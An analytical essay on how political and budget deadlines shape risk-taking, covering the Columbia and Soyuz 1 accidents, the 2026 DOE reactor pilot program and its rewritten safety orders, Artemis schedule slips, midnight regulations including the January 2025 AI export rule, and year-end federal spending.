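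Besides a flight rate, the shuttle program had a date to meet. On February 19, 2004, a shuttle was due to carry the Node 2 connecting module to the International Space Station. According to SlashGear's *The Columbia Disaster*, NASA had set the date with Congress in 2001 to calm concerns about a station that was late and over budget. Neither the station nor the shuttle needed the module that day, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board called the requirement artificial. NASA headquarters nevertheless distributed a screensaver that counted down to it. Managers could see how much of the remaining time a month spent studying foam would use up, but they had no comparable display of the risk.

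The date was still more than a year away when, on October 7, 2002, a piece of foam measuring about 4 by 5 by 12 inches broke off the same ramp and hit part of a booster. Specialists who had studied the pictures recommended classifying the loss as an "in-flight anomaly", which would have required NASA to fix the problem, or prove it harmless, before the next launch. Managers had classified every earlier loss they knew of from the ramp this way. This time they refused, and asked the tank's engineers to report on the cause by December 5, although the next shuttle was due to launch on November 10. They later postponed the report until after Columbia's return, so two missions flew before anyone had to explain the foam loss.

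Mulloy's waivers had allowed flights to continue despite a formal constraint, while the managers in 2002 avoided having a constraint. A fault's classification determines whether it can stop a launch, but it gets much less attention than a go/no-go vote.

The board concluded that the goal of delivering Node 2 on time encouraged managers to keep flying after the October strike. It also found that, during Columbia's mission, the belief that foam could not hurt the orbiter and the need to keep to the schedule outweighed engineers' concerns. It was more cautious about the managers' state of mind, saying that the date may have influenced them subtly.

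Managers had accepted foam loss long before anyone chose the February 2004 date, so the date cannot explain why they accepted it. Vaughan's account explains that better. Habit alone is less able to explain October 2002, when managers broke with their practice of recording these losses as anomalies. The schedule is a plausible reason for that change, but the board also suspected that managers had simply become used to foam, and the sequence of events does not favor either explanation.

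### Soyuz 1

The Soviet Union launched Soyuz 1 on April 23, 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, with Vladimir Komarov alone on board. This was a day after Lenin's birthday and eight days before May Day, in the year of the revolution's fiftieth anniversary. A second spacecraft was to follow with three cosmonauts and dock with the first so that two of them could cross over in spacesuits. One of Soyuz 1's solar panels failed to open, and Komarov had trouble controlling the ship. Controllers canceled the second launch and brought him home, but his main parachute did not come out, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

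The test record is the firmest evidence of haste. In the five months before Komarov's flight, the Soviet program attempted three uncrewed Soyuz flights, and each had a serious failure. The first spacecraft malfunctioned in orbit and self-destructed during its return. The second flight ended when the rocket burned on the launch pad. The third spacecraft came down with a hole in its heat shield and sank through the ice of the Aral Sea.

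It is less certain that the holidays set the date. Participants later described pressure from party leaders for a spectacular flight in time for the celebrations, and some named Leonid Brezhnev or Dmitri Ustinov, who oversaw the defense industry. These accounts are plausible, but the program had other reasons to hurry, including the race to the Moon and more than two years without a Soviet crew in space. A launch date close to a holiday is weak evidence by itself, because roughly one launch in ten would fall by chance within the ten days before Lenin's birthday, May Day, Victory Day or the anniversary of the revolution.

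The best-known version of the Soyuz 1 story has the weakest evidence. In a 1998 biography of Yuri Gagarin, Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony relied on the recollections of a former KGB officer, Venyamin Russayev. He said that Gagarin and others had listed 203 faults in a memorandum that their superiors suppressed, and that Komarov expected to die but would not withdraw because Gagarin, his backup, would have to fly instead. Historians have questioned this account, which dates from decades after the events, and no copy of the memorandum is known.

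Another uncrewed flight might have exposed the parachute fault, though the third test capsule's parachute had worked. After the Soyuz 1 accident, the program returned to uncrewed flights. Two empty Soyuz craft docked automatically on October 30, 1967, eight days before the fiftieth anniversary of the October Revolution, and no cosmonaut flew again until October 1968.

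## Meeting the date by changing the target or the rules

A program that can't finish its work in time may still meet its date if someone makes the task smaller or relaxes the rules. In 2025 and 2026 the U.S. government did some of both to have new nuclear reactors running by the country's 250th birthday. NASA made the task smaller when it turned a planned Moon landing into a docking test in Earth orbit.

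### Three reactors by July 4

On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Reforming Nuclear Reactor Testing at the Department of Energy* (2025). It directed the energy secretary to start a pilot program outside the national laboratories and to approve at least three reactors in it, "with the goal of achieving criticality" in each by July 4, 2026. That was 407 days away. The secretary had to approve the reactors, but criticality by that date was only a goal, and the order gave nobody a right to enforce it in court.

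The same order gave reactors at the Energy Department's own sites two years from the submission of a substantially complete application. Kathryn Huff, who ran the department's nuclear energy office from 2022 to 2024, told NPR that research reactors usually take at least two years from the start of construction. The pilot companies had about 13 months in total for applications, safety reviews and construction.

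The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an independent agency, normally licenses commercial reactors, but the Energy Department can authorize reactors built for its own research. Trump's order classed the new reactors as research because they would not sell electricity. In August 2025 the department picked 11 projects from 10 companies (Department of Energy, 2025). The companies had to pay for everything, including dismantling the reactors afterwards. In return they got a quicker route to approval, which would also help them raise private money.

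### The rewritten safety orders

The department can change its federal safety regulations only after public notice, but it can change its internal safety directives, called orders, on its own. Over the fall and winter, officials rewrote the orders that would apply to the new reactors. Brumfiel (2026) reported in NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* that the new versions were more than 750 pages shorter, a cut of about two-thirds. The department had already shared them with the ten companies but did not publish them until a month after his report.

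The old orders required operators to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even when the doses were already below the legal limit. The new orders drop that principle and the requirement that each critical safety system have one engineer responsible for understanding it. They also raise the dose a worker can receive before officials must investigate. A single 23-page directive replaced seven security directives totaling more than 500 pages.

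The wording of the orders is better evidence than their page counts, since a short rule can be as strict as a long one. The old orders prohibited radioactive discharges into public sewers, with limited exceptions. Under the new ones, such discharges only "should be avoided".

The department said that safety was its top priority and that the rules it cut were unnecessary. Some critics agreed in part. Huff thought the dose principle was worth reconsidering, because operators had often applied it too strictly, but she wanted the public to have a say. Christopher Hanson, a former NRC chairman whom Trump had fired, doubted that the cuts would save much time, because detailed rules had told companies exactly how to comply. A former NRC lawyer warned that companies might break other laws, such as the Clean Water Act, without realizing it.

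The deadline probably explains the speed of the changes better than the changes themselves. The administration wanted looser nuclear rules anyway, and the energy secretary, Chris Wright, justified ending the dose principle partly on cost grounds. But he approved that change in January 2026, and the rewritten orders had begun omitting the principle as early as August 2025, so staff were apparently working ahead of the formal decision.

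Reviewers were also short of time. About 30 department experts and a dozen on loan from the NRC had to examine 11 designs, which left roughly four people per design. Michigan Public (2025) reported that the nuclear energy office asked universities for volunteers to help speed up the safety reviews. The department also exempted the reactors from environmental reviews.

Trump's order gave each company a team to help advance its application. The team members reported directly to the energy secretary, who also had to deliver three reactors by July 4. At NASA in 1986, by contrast, the shuttle program's senior managers never heard the engineers' objection. Brumfiel points out that senior officials could use the reporting arrangement in Trump's order to press junior staff for faster reviews, though he does not report a case of it.

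### What a zero-power test shows

A reactor runs on a chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms. Physicists track it with a ratio:

*k* = fissions in one generation / fissions in the generation before

If *k* is 0.99, a thousand fissions shrink to about 370 after a hundred generations, and the reaction dies out unless an outside source keeps supplying neutrons. At *k* = 1 the reaction sustains itself and the reactor is called *critical*. Despite the name, this is the normal state of any working reactor.

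A *zero-power* test brings a reactor to criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, at a power so low that it produces essentially no measurable heat. Engineers can check whether they have loaded the right amount of fuel and whether the controls affect the reaction as predicted, but not whether the cooling works under load, how materials behave after months of heat and radiation, or whether the plant can make electricity. Valar Atomics, a reactor developer, made the same distinction when it said "Criticality proves the physics; power operations prove the engineering" in a statement quoted in POWER's *Valar Atomic's Ward 250 Becomes Second Reactor to Go Critical* (2026).

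Such a test also omits the most dangerous part of running a reactor, which is the heat it keeps producing after shutdown. Immediately after a long run at full power, decaying fission products still produce about 6 percent of the full-power heat. This heat melted the cores at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. A zero-power test leaves almost none of it, so the test is much safer than normal operation and provides little evidence of how safe normal operation would be. The Department of Energy nevertheless announced that the first of these tests validated the "safety and operational performance" of the reactor.

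Four reactors reached criticality by the deadline, and a fifth followed a month later.

| Reactor | Critical in 2026 | Place | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antares Mark-0 | June 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Valar Ward 250 | June 18 | Utah San Rafael Energy Lab, a site outside the national laboratories | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Deployable Energy Unity | June 30 | Idaho National Laboratory | Nuclear Energy Launch Pad |
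| Aalo Critical Test Reactor | July 4 | Idaho National Laboratory | Reactor Pilot Program |
| Oklo Groves-1 | August 5 | Private land near Lockhart, Texas | Reactor Pilot Program |

Criticality was the goal from the start, and nobody lowered it. It was achievable in 13 months because it comes early in a reactor's development. Valar set itself a harder target, saying in May that it aimed to produce power by July 4. It began raising the power after its zero-power test, and by late June the reactor was producing tens of kilowatts of heat. Aalo divided the job, as most companies under a fixed date would. It went critical first and left the tests of its sodium systems, full power and electricity for later, according to POWER's *Aalo Atomics' Test Reactor Reaches Criticality at INL* (2026).

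### Which reactors counted

On July 1 the Department of Energy (2026) declared that Unity had fulfilled the president's order. But Unity belonged to a successor program, the Nuclear Energy Launch Pad, which had selected it only in April. The 11 projects in the original pilot program, which did not include Unity, had produced two critical reactors by then. Aalo's became the third when it started up about 20 minutes into July 4.

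Aalo's success solved the problem with the program but not the one with location. The order called for reactors outside the national laboratories, and only Valar's met that condition by the date. In August, Oklo's became the second to meet it. A third, built by Last Energy at a Texas A&M University campus, was still waiting for its readiness review in late November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026), a blog post that otherwise celebrates the program for beating its goal.

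The Department of Energy's page for the program describes the goal as three reactors "located outside of the national laboratories". This wording weakens the possible defense that "outside the national laboratories" meant outside the laboratories' usual approval process. In its June and July 2026 announcements, the department left out that condition and referred to three advanced reactors.

The definition of a reactor was also open to interpretation. Valar had taken a test core critical in November 2025 at a government research center in Nevada. Los Alamos National Laboratory took a microreactor experiment critical at the same center in the spring of 2026, before Antares reached criticality, but announced it only at the end of July. The department counted neither, although including them would have helped it reach three sooner, so officials were strict in this respect.

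Moving the work to Idaho may have been the safest choice the companies made. The laboratory is remote, its staff have decades of experience with test reactors, and it already has guards and emergency crews. If the department had insisted on the original wording, some companies might have had to either rush to prepare a new site or miss the date. The move mainly weakened the claim of success, since building outside a national laboratory is harder and closer to what commercial customers will need.

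### Learning by building, and forgetting

Supporters of the program argue that nuclear companies had spent decades designing reactors on paper. Nick Touran, a nuclear engineer whose company wasn't in the program, told NPR that building small reactors and looking for a market was much better than "sitting there talking about it" (Boise State Public Radio, *Red, white and glowing blue*, 2026).

The Breakthrough Journal's *From Paper to Real-Life Reactors* (2026) makes this case most fully. It argues that when the first real test of a design is also the first commercial plant, each problem turns up where it costs the most to fix. This happened with the two large reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, where builders had to stop, solve a problem, sometimes ask the regulator for approval, and then continue. A prototype exposes the same problems while they are still small, such as a part that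 doesn't fit or an assembly sequence that doesn't work on site. The article concedes that July 4 was chosen for effect and matched no specific need, but it says the date pushed some developers to abandon decade-long timelines.

Edwin Lyman, the director of nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, calls the race "essentially an exercise in public relations". He says that it is easy to move fast by bending the rules, and that a working test reactor is a long way from one that can produce electricity steadily and safely. He is also concerned about theft, because several designs use uranium enriched to higher levels than the fuel in ordinary power plants. His organization adds in *Breaking News Discovery of Rewritten Nuclear Safety, Security Directives* that the old principles incorporated lessons from the Chernobyl and Fukushima disasters.

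These arguments conflict less than they seem to. A company can learn a lot from a prototype and still need someone to understand each safety system, and the case for prototypes doesn't depend on weaker sewer rules. The disagreement is about whether the companies could have built so quickly under the old orders. No company tried, so the program offers no comparison. Lyman also worries less about these five reactors than about later ones, because standards relaxed for a few small tests could carry over to dozens of reactors near towns.

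In October 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) finalized a rule that lets companies use analyses and test data from reactors that the Energy or Defense Department has already authorized. Applicants must still show that the earlier work meets NRC rules and account for any changes since. The commission's chairman, Ho Nieh, denied that this was a shortcut. He wants to review new designs in about 18 months, compared with almost 42 for an earlier small reactor by NuScale. Test data are useful whatever rules the test followed, but a safety analysis could bring the departments' looser standards into NRC licensing unless the commission's reviewers check for them.

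### What a few months without an accident can show

Suppose that none of the five reactors had an accident between starting up and late November 2026. If all five had run without a break, which they did not, they would have accumulated about two reactor-years. (Antares has already taken Mark-0 apart to make room for a successor.) If accidents happen at random at a rate of λ per reactor-year, then

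chance of no accident in *T* reactor-years = e^(−λ*T*)

A very safe design, averaging one serious accident per 10,000 reactor-years, has a 99.98 percent chance of running for two reactor-years without one, and a design a hundred times more dangerous has a 98 percent chance. A clean record that short is weak evidence of safety, as it was for the shuttle's first 24 flights. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 reactor-years without a serious accident. The 96 power reactors now operating in the United States would need more than 300 years to accumulate that many. Regulators therefore rely on analysis and component tests, and need good rules for both.

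The SL-1 accident showed that a trouble-free start is little evidence that a reactor is safe. SL-1, a small Army reactor at what is now Idaho National Laboratory, went critical in August 1958. More than two years later, on January 3, 1961, while the reactor was shut down for maintenance, a crew member pulled the central control rod too far out by hand. The power surged within milliseconds, and the accident killed all three men there. Partly because of SL-1, designers now avoid reactors in which withdrawing a single rod can cause such a surge.

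Some rule changes would do harm too slowly for anyone to notice. Suppose that 50 workers each receive an extra 10 millisieverts a year because a company builds thinner shielding. (A typical American gets about 6 a year from natural and medical sources together.) By a standard estimate, each sievert adds about a 5 percent risk of fatal cancer, so one year's work would cause an expected 50 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.025 extra deaths, probably decades later. Even if the estimate is right, the effect would not appear in any accident report. Weaker security also makes no visible difference until somebody tries to steal the fuel.

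A few months of operation do show that the companies could get fuel, build quickly and train operators, and that their calculations of *k* were about right. Longer tests will show more. Antares plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027, and another company, Radiant, plans a campaign that builds up to the equivalent of 60 days at full power.

### Artemis and the 2024 landing

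In March 2019 Vice President Mike Pence told NASA to land astronauts on the Moon within five years. The agency had been planning for 2028. The new date, 2024, would be the last full year of Trump's second term if he won reelection. Pence said that if NASA could not do it, the government should change the organization, not the mission.

NASA's program, Artemis, had a date like Apollo's but no comparable surge of money. For fiscal 2021 Congress provided only about a quarter of what NASA had requested for the lander. In August 2021 NASA's inspector general reported that new spacesuits would not be ready before April 2025, which alone made a 2024 landing impossible. Three months later Bill Nelson, President Biden's NASA administrator, gave up the date. He blamed the lack of money and a lawsuit over the lander contract, and said the target had never been technically feasible.

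| When NASA gave the date | Planned landing |
|---|---|
| Before March 2019 | 2028 |
| March 2019 | 2024 |
| November 2021 | 2025 at the earliest |
| January 2024 | September 2026 |
| December 2024 | Mid-2027 |
| February 2026 | 2028 |

Over seven years, the planned landing slipped from 2024 to 2028, the year NASA had been aiming for before Pence spoke. The 2024 date may still have been useful, because without it NASA might have ordered a lander later and might now have a goal of landing in the 2030s. But it did not make a landing possible in 2024, and after 2021 each new date lasted about one to two years.

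### A landing mission becomes a docking test

Under the old plan, Artemis III would have landed astronauts on the Moon. The lander, a version of SpaceX's Starship, would first have refueled in Earth orbit from a series of tanker flights, which nobody had done on that scale. The crew would have flown to the Moon in the Orion capsule and docked with the lander there. Two of them would then have gone down to the surface near the south pole, in new spacesuits, and come back up. Most of these steps would have been firsts for the crew and equipment.

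In its annual report, published in February 2026, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo 1 fire, urged NASA to rethink Artemis III's demanding goals and spread the risk better. That same week Jared Isaacman, NASA's new head, announced that Artemis III would stay in low Earth orbit in 2027 and practice docking with SpaceX's lander, Blue Origin's, or both. Artemis IV would make the first landing in 2028, and NASA hoped for a second that year. Isaacman also wanted to launch more often, because crews and engineers lose their skills when flights are three years apart. Artemis I flew without a crew in November 2022, and Artemis II did not follow until April 2026, when it took four astronauts around the Moon.

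There is a strong case that NASA changed the plan for safety reasons. An independent panel had asked for a change, and the new plan resembles Apollo 9's test of the lunar module in Earth orbit. A crew with a faulty docking port can get home from low orbit within hours, but the return from the Moon takes days. NASA also accepted a later landing than it had officially planned.

There is also good evidence that the date mattered. In December 2025 Trump, whose term ends on January 20, 2029, had signed an executive order calling for Americans to return to the Moon by 2028. By then few people expected the lander to be ready in 2027. In October the acting head of NASA had said that SpaceX was behind and had reopened the contract to competitors. A docking test requires much less of a lander than a landing does, so NASA could still fly a mission called Artemis III in 2027 while work continued on a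 lander that could reach the Moon's surface. The new plan dropped the 2027 landing date but kept the president's 2028 target.

Splitting the mission doesn't automatically make the program safer, because the added flight carries its own risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each launch and return has a 1 percent chance of killing the crew. Suppose also that the docking or life-support equipment has a 10 percent chance of a serious fault, which would kill the crew 20 percent of the time near the Moon but 2 percent of the time in Earth orbit. The other risks of landing are the same in both plans, so the comparison can leave them out.

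one mission: 1% + 10% × 20% = 3.0%

test flight, then landing: (1% + 10% × 2%) + (1% + 2% × 20%) = 2.6%

The second line assumes that the test finds most faults and NASA fixes them, which leaves a 2 percent chance of a serious fault on the landing mission. The total risk falls only slightly, because two crews now have to launch and return, but the landing crew's risk falls from 3.0 to 1.4 percent.

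If NASA learns nothing from the test flight, or has no time to act on what it learns, the chance of a fault on the landing mission stays at 10 percent. The total then rises to 1.2 + 3.0 = 4.2 percent, which is worse than under the original plan. So the new plan makes the program safer only if the schedule leaves time for repairs between the two flights. Those repairs come late, like testing in any program with a fixed end date, and the time for them is easily cut.

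If Artemis III, a docking test in Earth orbit, flies at the end of 2027, NASA will have at most 13 months to study the results, change the lander and land on the Moon before the president leaves office. SpaceX also has to refuel Starship in orbit and land one on the Moon without a crew, and Artemis III will do neither. In late 2026 the goal was still a landing in 2028. A landing in mid-2029 might still beat China, which aims to put astronauts on the Moon before 2030, but it would take place under another president.

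## Rushes at the end of a term or a budget year

Unlike a late Moon landing, an unfinished regulation often can't be completed under the next president, because the new appointees may decline to finish it. Agencies therefore rush out midnight regulations between the election and the inauguration. They rush again every September to commit money they are about to lose. Both deadlines are known well in advance, and economists have measured what officials do as each one approaches.

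### Why officials hurry after an election

Appointees lose their authority on inauguration day. If the other party has won, they expect their successors to abandon unfinished work, so a rule they don't sign by January may never be issued. Signing it is also less politically risky than it was in October, since voters can no longer punish the president for it. They are in the same position as the departing leader in the earlier example, who launches early because someone else will have to deal with any failure.

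Congress also has less influence over departing agency heads, because they don't need next year's budget. Cochran (2001), in *The Cinderella Constraint*, named the end-of-term rush of regulations after the fairy tale, in which the magic ends at midnight. Regulations increase during an election year, but the steepest rise comes after the vote. Cochran also considered whether presidents were using regulations to win votes, in which case most of the increase should come before the election.

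### The legal clock

The further a late rule has advanced by noon on January 20, the more firmly it binds the next administration. A new administration can withdraw a rule that the Federal Register, the government's daily journal, has not yet released. Such withdrawals are few, but Febrizio (2022) notes that they have kept significant rules from becoming law.

The Federal Register posts documents for public inspection shortly before it publishes them. In 2022 a federal appeals court decided that once a final rule is posted, an agency can't withdraw it without first asking the public for comment (GW Regulatory Studies Center, *Court Decision Extends the Period for Issuing Midnight Rules*, 2022). The ruling gives an outgoing administration slightly more time, since it now only has to get a rule posted rather than published.

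After a rule is published, the law generally requires a wait of 30 days before it takes effect, or 60 for a major rule (broadly, one with an economic effect of at least $100 million a year). To be in force on inauguration day, a major rule therefore has to be published by November 21, about two weeks after the election, and an ordinary rule by December 21. New presidents routinely ask agencies to consider postponing rules that have not yet taken effect. To undo a rule already in force, the new administration usually has to propose a repeal, take comments and justify the change, which can take years.

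The *Congressional Review Act* of 1996 offers a faster way to cancel a rule. Congress can do so by a simple majority in both houses, with no filibuster in the Senate, if the president signs the resolution. The agency then may not issue a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it. Presidents rarely sign resolutions canceling their own administrations' rules. According to American Action Forum (2025), a center-right think tank, these resolutions typically succeed only when the White House has changed parties and the new president's party controls both chambers.

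A new Congress can also review some rules submitted to the previous one. If an agency submits a rule with fewer than 60 legislative days left in the session, the law treats it as resubmitted on the 15th day of the new Congress, which then gets a full 60-day window. Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Congressional Review Act* (2026) calls this the lookback mechanism. Congress meets on few days in the fall of an election year, so the lookback period is much longer than 60 calendar days. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center, the House's period in 2024 ran from August 16 to January 3, about 140 days.

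Agencies can't know in advance when the Congressional Review Act's lookback period will begin, because the date depends on when Congress adjourns for good. For 2024, the Congressional Research Service's *CRA Lookback Period Currently Estimated to Begin in August 1 Time Frame* gave a date two weeks earlier than the House's eventual one. An agency that wants to keep a rule out of the period has to finish it with weeks to spare, and the Biden administration issued many of its biggest rules in April and May 2024. The act moved part of the midnight rush to the spring, before the election.

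Finishing a rule early also protects it less than it used to. *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026) lists a resolution against the Bureau of Land Management's April 2022 plan for Alaska's petroleum reserve. GAO determined that the plan counted as a rule under the act, which opened it to a vote three years later.

### Counting midnight rules

Cochran used the number of pages in the Federal Register to measure regulation from 1948 onward. He compared November to January after presidential elections with the same months in other years, allowing for economic growth and for which party held power. The simplest version of his model works with the logarithm of the page count and gives election years a coefficient of 0.155:

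pages after an election / pages in the same months of other years = e^0.155 ≈ 1.17

That is an increase of about 17 percent. A second version replaces the election with the share of cabinet officers and major agency heads who leave. The predicted increase is about 27 percent (e^0.242) if all of them leave and about 13 percent if half do. Republican and Democratic administrations behaved alike.

Federal Register pages grew enormously over the period, and two series that both trend upward can look related when they aren't. Davies and de Rugy (2008), in *Midnight Regulations*, criticized Cochran on this ground. They corrected for the trend and used monthly data from 1975 to 2006, measuring each month's pages as a share of the year's total. An average month has 8.3 percent of the pages. In November and December after a presidential election, the share was 1.4 percentage points higher:

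(8.3 + 1.4) / 8.3 ≈ 1.17

The two 17 percent figures match partly by luck, since Cochran compared the same months in different years and Davies and de Rugy compared different months in the same year. Davies and de Rugy also covered only eight presidential elections. They expected a bigger surge when the White House changes parties and found one, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance.

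Page counts are a crude measure because notices and repeals fill pages too, and a long rule can matter less than a short one. McLaughlin (2008), in *Empirical Tests for Midnight Regulations and Their Effect on OIRA Review*, instead counted rules in the records of the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews important regulations before agencies issue them. Between 1994 and 2007, agencies sent OIRA about seven more economically significant rules a month in midnight periods than at other times.

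McLaughlin's working paper describes seven more economically significant rules a month as an increase of about 8 percent, which can't be right. OIRA reviewed about 53 rules a month in those years, and about 17 percent of them were economically significant, so a normal month had about nine. Seven more is an increase of roughly 80 percent. The summary of the published version, *The Consequences of Midnight Regulations and Other Surges in Regulatory Activity*, is consistent with this, reporting that submissions nearly doubled. GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* compared the last 120 days of the Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations with the same period in other years and found a larger surge, to about 2.5 times the usual number.

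Agencies may also rush when control of Congress is about to change. Cabinet departments as a group finished more rules after the 1994 midterm election, in which Republicans won both houses, than in Clinton's last three months as president.

### Less time for White House review

OIRA's staff doesn't grow when the rules pile up. McLaughlin found that each additional economically significant rule in a month shortened the average review by about half a day, or two-thirds of a day in the published version. Seven extra rules would shorten an average 50-day review by about four days.

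McLaughlin estimates that, after allowing for the number of rules, reviews in the midnight period of 2000–2001 took 25 days less than usual, or about half the normal time. Congestion explains little of the difference, and the published version of the study suggests that political pressure to approve rules quickly was a cause. But the estimate rests on three months at the end of one presidency, so it may reflect something specific to Clinton's departure. Review time is also an imperfect measure of scrutiny, as McLaughlin acknowledges, because a rule may sit untouched for most of its review.

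In an OIRA review, as in a NASA readiness review, someone outside the team examines the work before it goes out. When agencies rush out midnight rules, the reviewer has more to examine in less time, and the official seeking approval often works for the same outgoing president. Drug reviewers also face fixed deadlines, but theirs recur throughout the year.

### Were the rules really rushed?

A regulation can easily take four years or more from start to publication, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *The Midnight Regulation Phenomenon*. A presidential term is also four years, so if a new administration starts its rules in the first year and each takes almost four years, they will all come out at the end of the term even if nobody hurries.

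*Midnight Rules*, a 2012 recommendation by the Administrative Conference of the United States, supports this explanation. The conference, a federal agency that studies government procedure, concluded that most midnight rules were under active consideration long before the election, that many were routine, and that others had to meet year-end deadlines set by Congress or the courts. It found only isolated cases in which an administration might have timed a rule to avoid accountability, and it considered the practice less unseemly than its reputation suggests.

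The Mercatus Center, which published Cochran, Davies and de Rugy, and McLaughlin, is generally skeptical of regulation. The conference's chairman, who had proposed its study, was an Obama appointee, and Roll Call's *Obama Inches Closer to Midnight Rules* (2012) noted that rejecting a ban would leave Obama free to issue last-minute rules himself. The researchers' politics don't make their findings wrong. Mercatus scholars counted the rules, and the conference examined when agencies had begun them. The two sets of findings don't really conflict, because an agency can work on a rule for years and still hurry the last few weeks.

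Evidence on the quality of these rules is thinner. GAO found that agencies were more likely to give notice and take public comments on rules they issued at the end of a presidency, but less likely to give Congress the required time for review. The GW center reports that the economist Jerry Ellig and his coauthors found lower-quality analysis behind midnight rules, and the Mercatus Center found the same for rules from the end of the Bush administration. These findings concern how well agencies explained a rule's costs and benefits. A badly explained rule may still work well, and nobody seems to have compared how midnight rules and others performed once they were in force.

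Midnight rules are more exposed to repeal, even when they have been prepared for years. The Labor Department worked for about ten years on a standard to prevent injuries from repetitive work and heavy lifting. It published the standard on November 14, 2000, a week after the election and just early enough for the rule to take effect before Clinton left office. Congress canceled it in March 2001, in the first use of the Congressional Review Act. The Congressional Research Service later counted 20 rules overturned under the act, 18 of them issued by a previous administration. These are a tiny share of the total, since agencies issue thousands of rules a year.

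The conference advised against shutting down rulemaking after an election. It wanted administrations to publish important proposals well before the vote, explain the timing of any significant rule they issue afterwards, and consider giving that rule an effective date at least 90 days into the next presidency so that the new team could review it first. Asking agencies to stop early has not worked well. In *Stroke of Midnight*, Dudley, who headed OIRA under George W. Bush, describes a memo in which Bush's chief of staff urged restraint in the final months. The administration still issued late rules on guns in national parks and on endangered species, which the White House Transition Project's *Midnight Rulemaking* (2012) lists as controversial.

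### The AI measures of January 2025

President Biden's administration issued four measures on AI or advanced chips in its last full week.

| Date | Measure | Earlier work | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 13 | Commerce Department rule on exports of AI chips and model weights (the "AI diffusion" rule) | Chip export controls since October 2022 | Commerce announced its repeal on May 13, 2025 |
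| January 14 | Executive order on sites and power for AI data centers | White House talks with industry from September 2024 | President Trump revoked it on July 23, 2025 |
| January 15 | Commerce rule making chip factories check their customers more closely | Discovery in the fall of 2024 that advanced chips had reached Huawei | Not part of the May 2025 repeal |
| January 16 | Executive order on cybersecurity, including the use of AI in defense | A broader cybersecurity order from 2021 | Trump amended it in June 2025 |

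The diffusion rule was the most ambitious. It let companies ship advanced AI chips freely to 18 close allies, limited how many most other countries could buy, and kept the existing bans on China and other rivals. It also required licenses to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed AI models. Officials had been tightening chip controls for more than two years, but limits on most of the world were new. Nvidia complained that the administration had drafted them in secret.

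A 2018 law exempts export controls from the usual requirement to ask for public comment first. Commerce could therefore issue the rule and put it formally into effect a week before the inauguration. But companies had until May 15, 115 days into the new presidency, to send comments and to comply with most of the rule. The delay was close to what the Administrative Conference had recommended. Gina Raimondo, the outgoing commerce secretary, said she expected her successors might make changes.

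The new administration scrapped the rule two days before companies had to comply. Because of the same exemption, it didn't need to take comments first, and it didn't need Congress either. The compliance date had in effect set a deadline for the decision.

The repeal is weak evidence about whether haste made the rule worse. Trump's officials objected to its substance, saying it would burden American companies and offend dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. Since companies never had to comply with most of it, nobody learned how well it would have worked.

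Executive orders are easier still to undo, because a president can revoke one with a signature. The data center order set its own political dates, with the first sites due to operate by the end of 2027. Trump revoked the order, but his Energy Department kept offering federal land for AI data centers, with the same target year, because the new administration wanted the policy too. An outgoing government can use its fastest tools in its last week, but its successor can undo most of what they do just as fast.

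### Money that expires on September 30

Liebman and Mahoney (2013), in *Do Expiring Budgets Lead to Wasteful Year-End Spending?*, studied what the September cut-off does to federal contracts.

Their explanation begins with caution rather than laziness. Suppose an agency has 100 to spend, and keeps 60 of it for the second half of the year in case of an emergency. No emergency comes, and it has only 40 worth of good projects left. It can return the remaining 20 to the Treasury, and perhaps persuade Congress that it needs less next year, or spend it on something of little value. The agency spends it. (The figures are invented.)

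The economists examined 14.6 million contracts from fiscal years 2004 to 2009, worth $2.6 trillion. The last week of the year accounted for 8.7 percent of spending, almost five times the average for the other weeks. The surge appeared in all the major agencies and was strongest for purchases such as building repairs, office furniture and computers. A former procurement officer on the West Coast told them that at 9 p.m. every September 30 he got a call from colleagues in the East, where the fiscal year had just ended, asking whether he could use the three hours he had left. Consistent with his account, spending on small contracts on the last day was 75 percent higher in the Pacific time zone.

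Late budgets add to the rush. Congress didn't finish its annual spending bills on time in any year from 2000 to 2009, and a delay of ten weeks raised the share of the year's spending that fell in the last week by about one percentage point.

#### Lower scores for year-end IT projects

A surge isn't necessarily wasteful, since agencies can plan for leftover money. To test quality, Liebman and Mahoney used a government website that rated major IT projects from 0 to 10. The rating combined cost, schedule and the judgment of the agency's chief information officer. Their data covered 686 projects worth $130 billion. They classed a project as year-end if the agency signed its first contract in the last seven days of September.

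Projects rated in the bottom two of five bands received 48.7 percent of year-end project spending, compared with 8.6 percent during the rest of the year. A few very large failures account for much of that gap. If every project counts equally, the shares are 10.6 and 5.7 percent. With controls for year, agency and project type, year-end projects had 2.2 to 5.6 times the odds of a lower score. A project that would normally have a 20 percent chance of a low score would have a chance of roughly 35 to 58 percent at year-end.

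The result depends almost entirely on the chief information officers' opinions. Cost and schedule ratings showed no significant difference, perhaps because agencies can reset the milestones they miss. Officers might also rate a project lower because they remember the September rush. Liebman and Mahoney checked this by comparing officers with more than three years at their agency to newer ones, and the drop in officers' ratings was similar for both groups. They also compared projects from the same contracting office, where they could identify it, and found a similar drop, so bad offices that always buy late don't explain the result.

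The website listed only projects still active in 2010. Agencies had probably canceled some of the worst year-end projects by then, which would make the true gap larger. CMS signed the main HealthCare.gov contract on the last day of a fiscal year, though the date alone doesn't show that expiring money influenced the timing.

#### The Justice Department's exception

Another innocent explanation is that agencies might buy the most important things first and leave the least important for September. Quality would then fall at the end of the year even if the money never expired, and letting agencies keep it longer would not prevent the drop.

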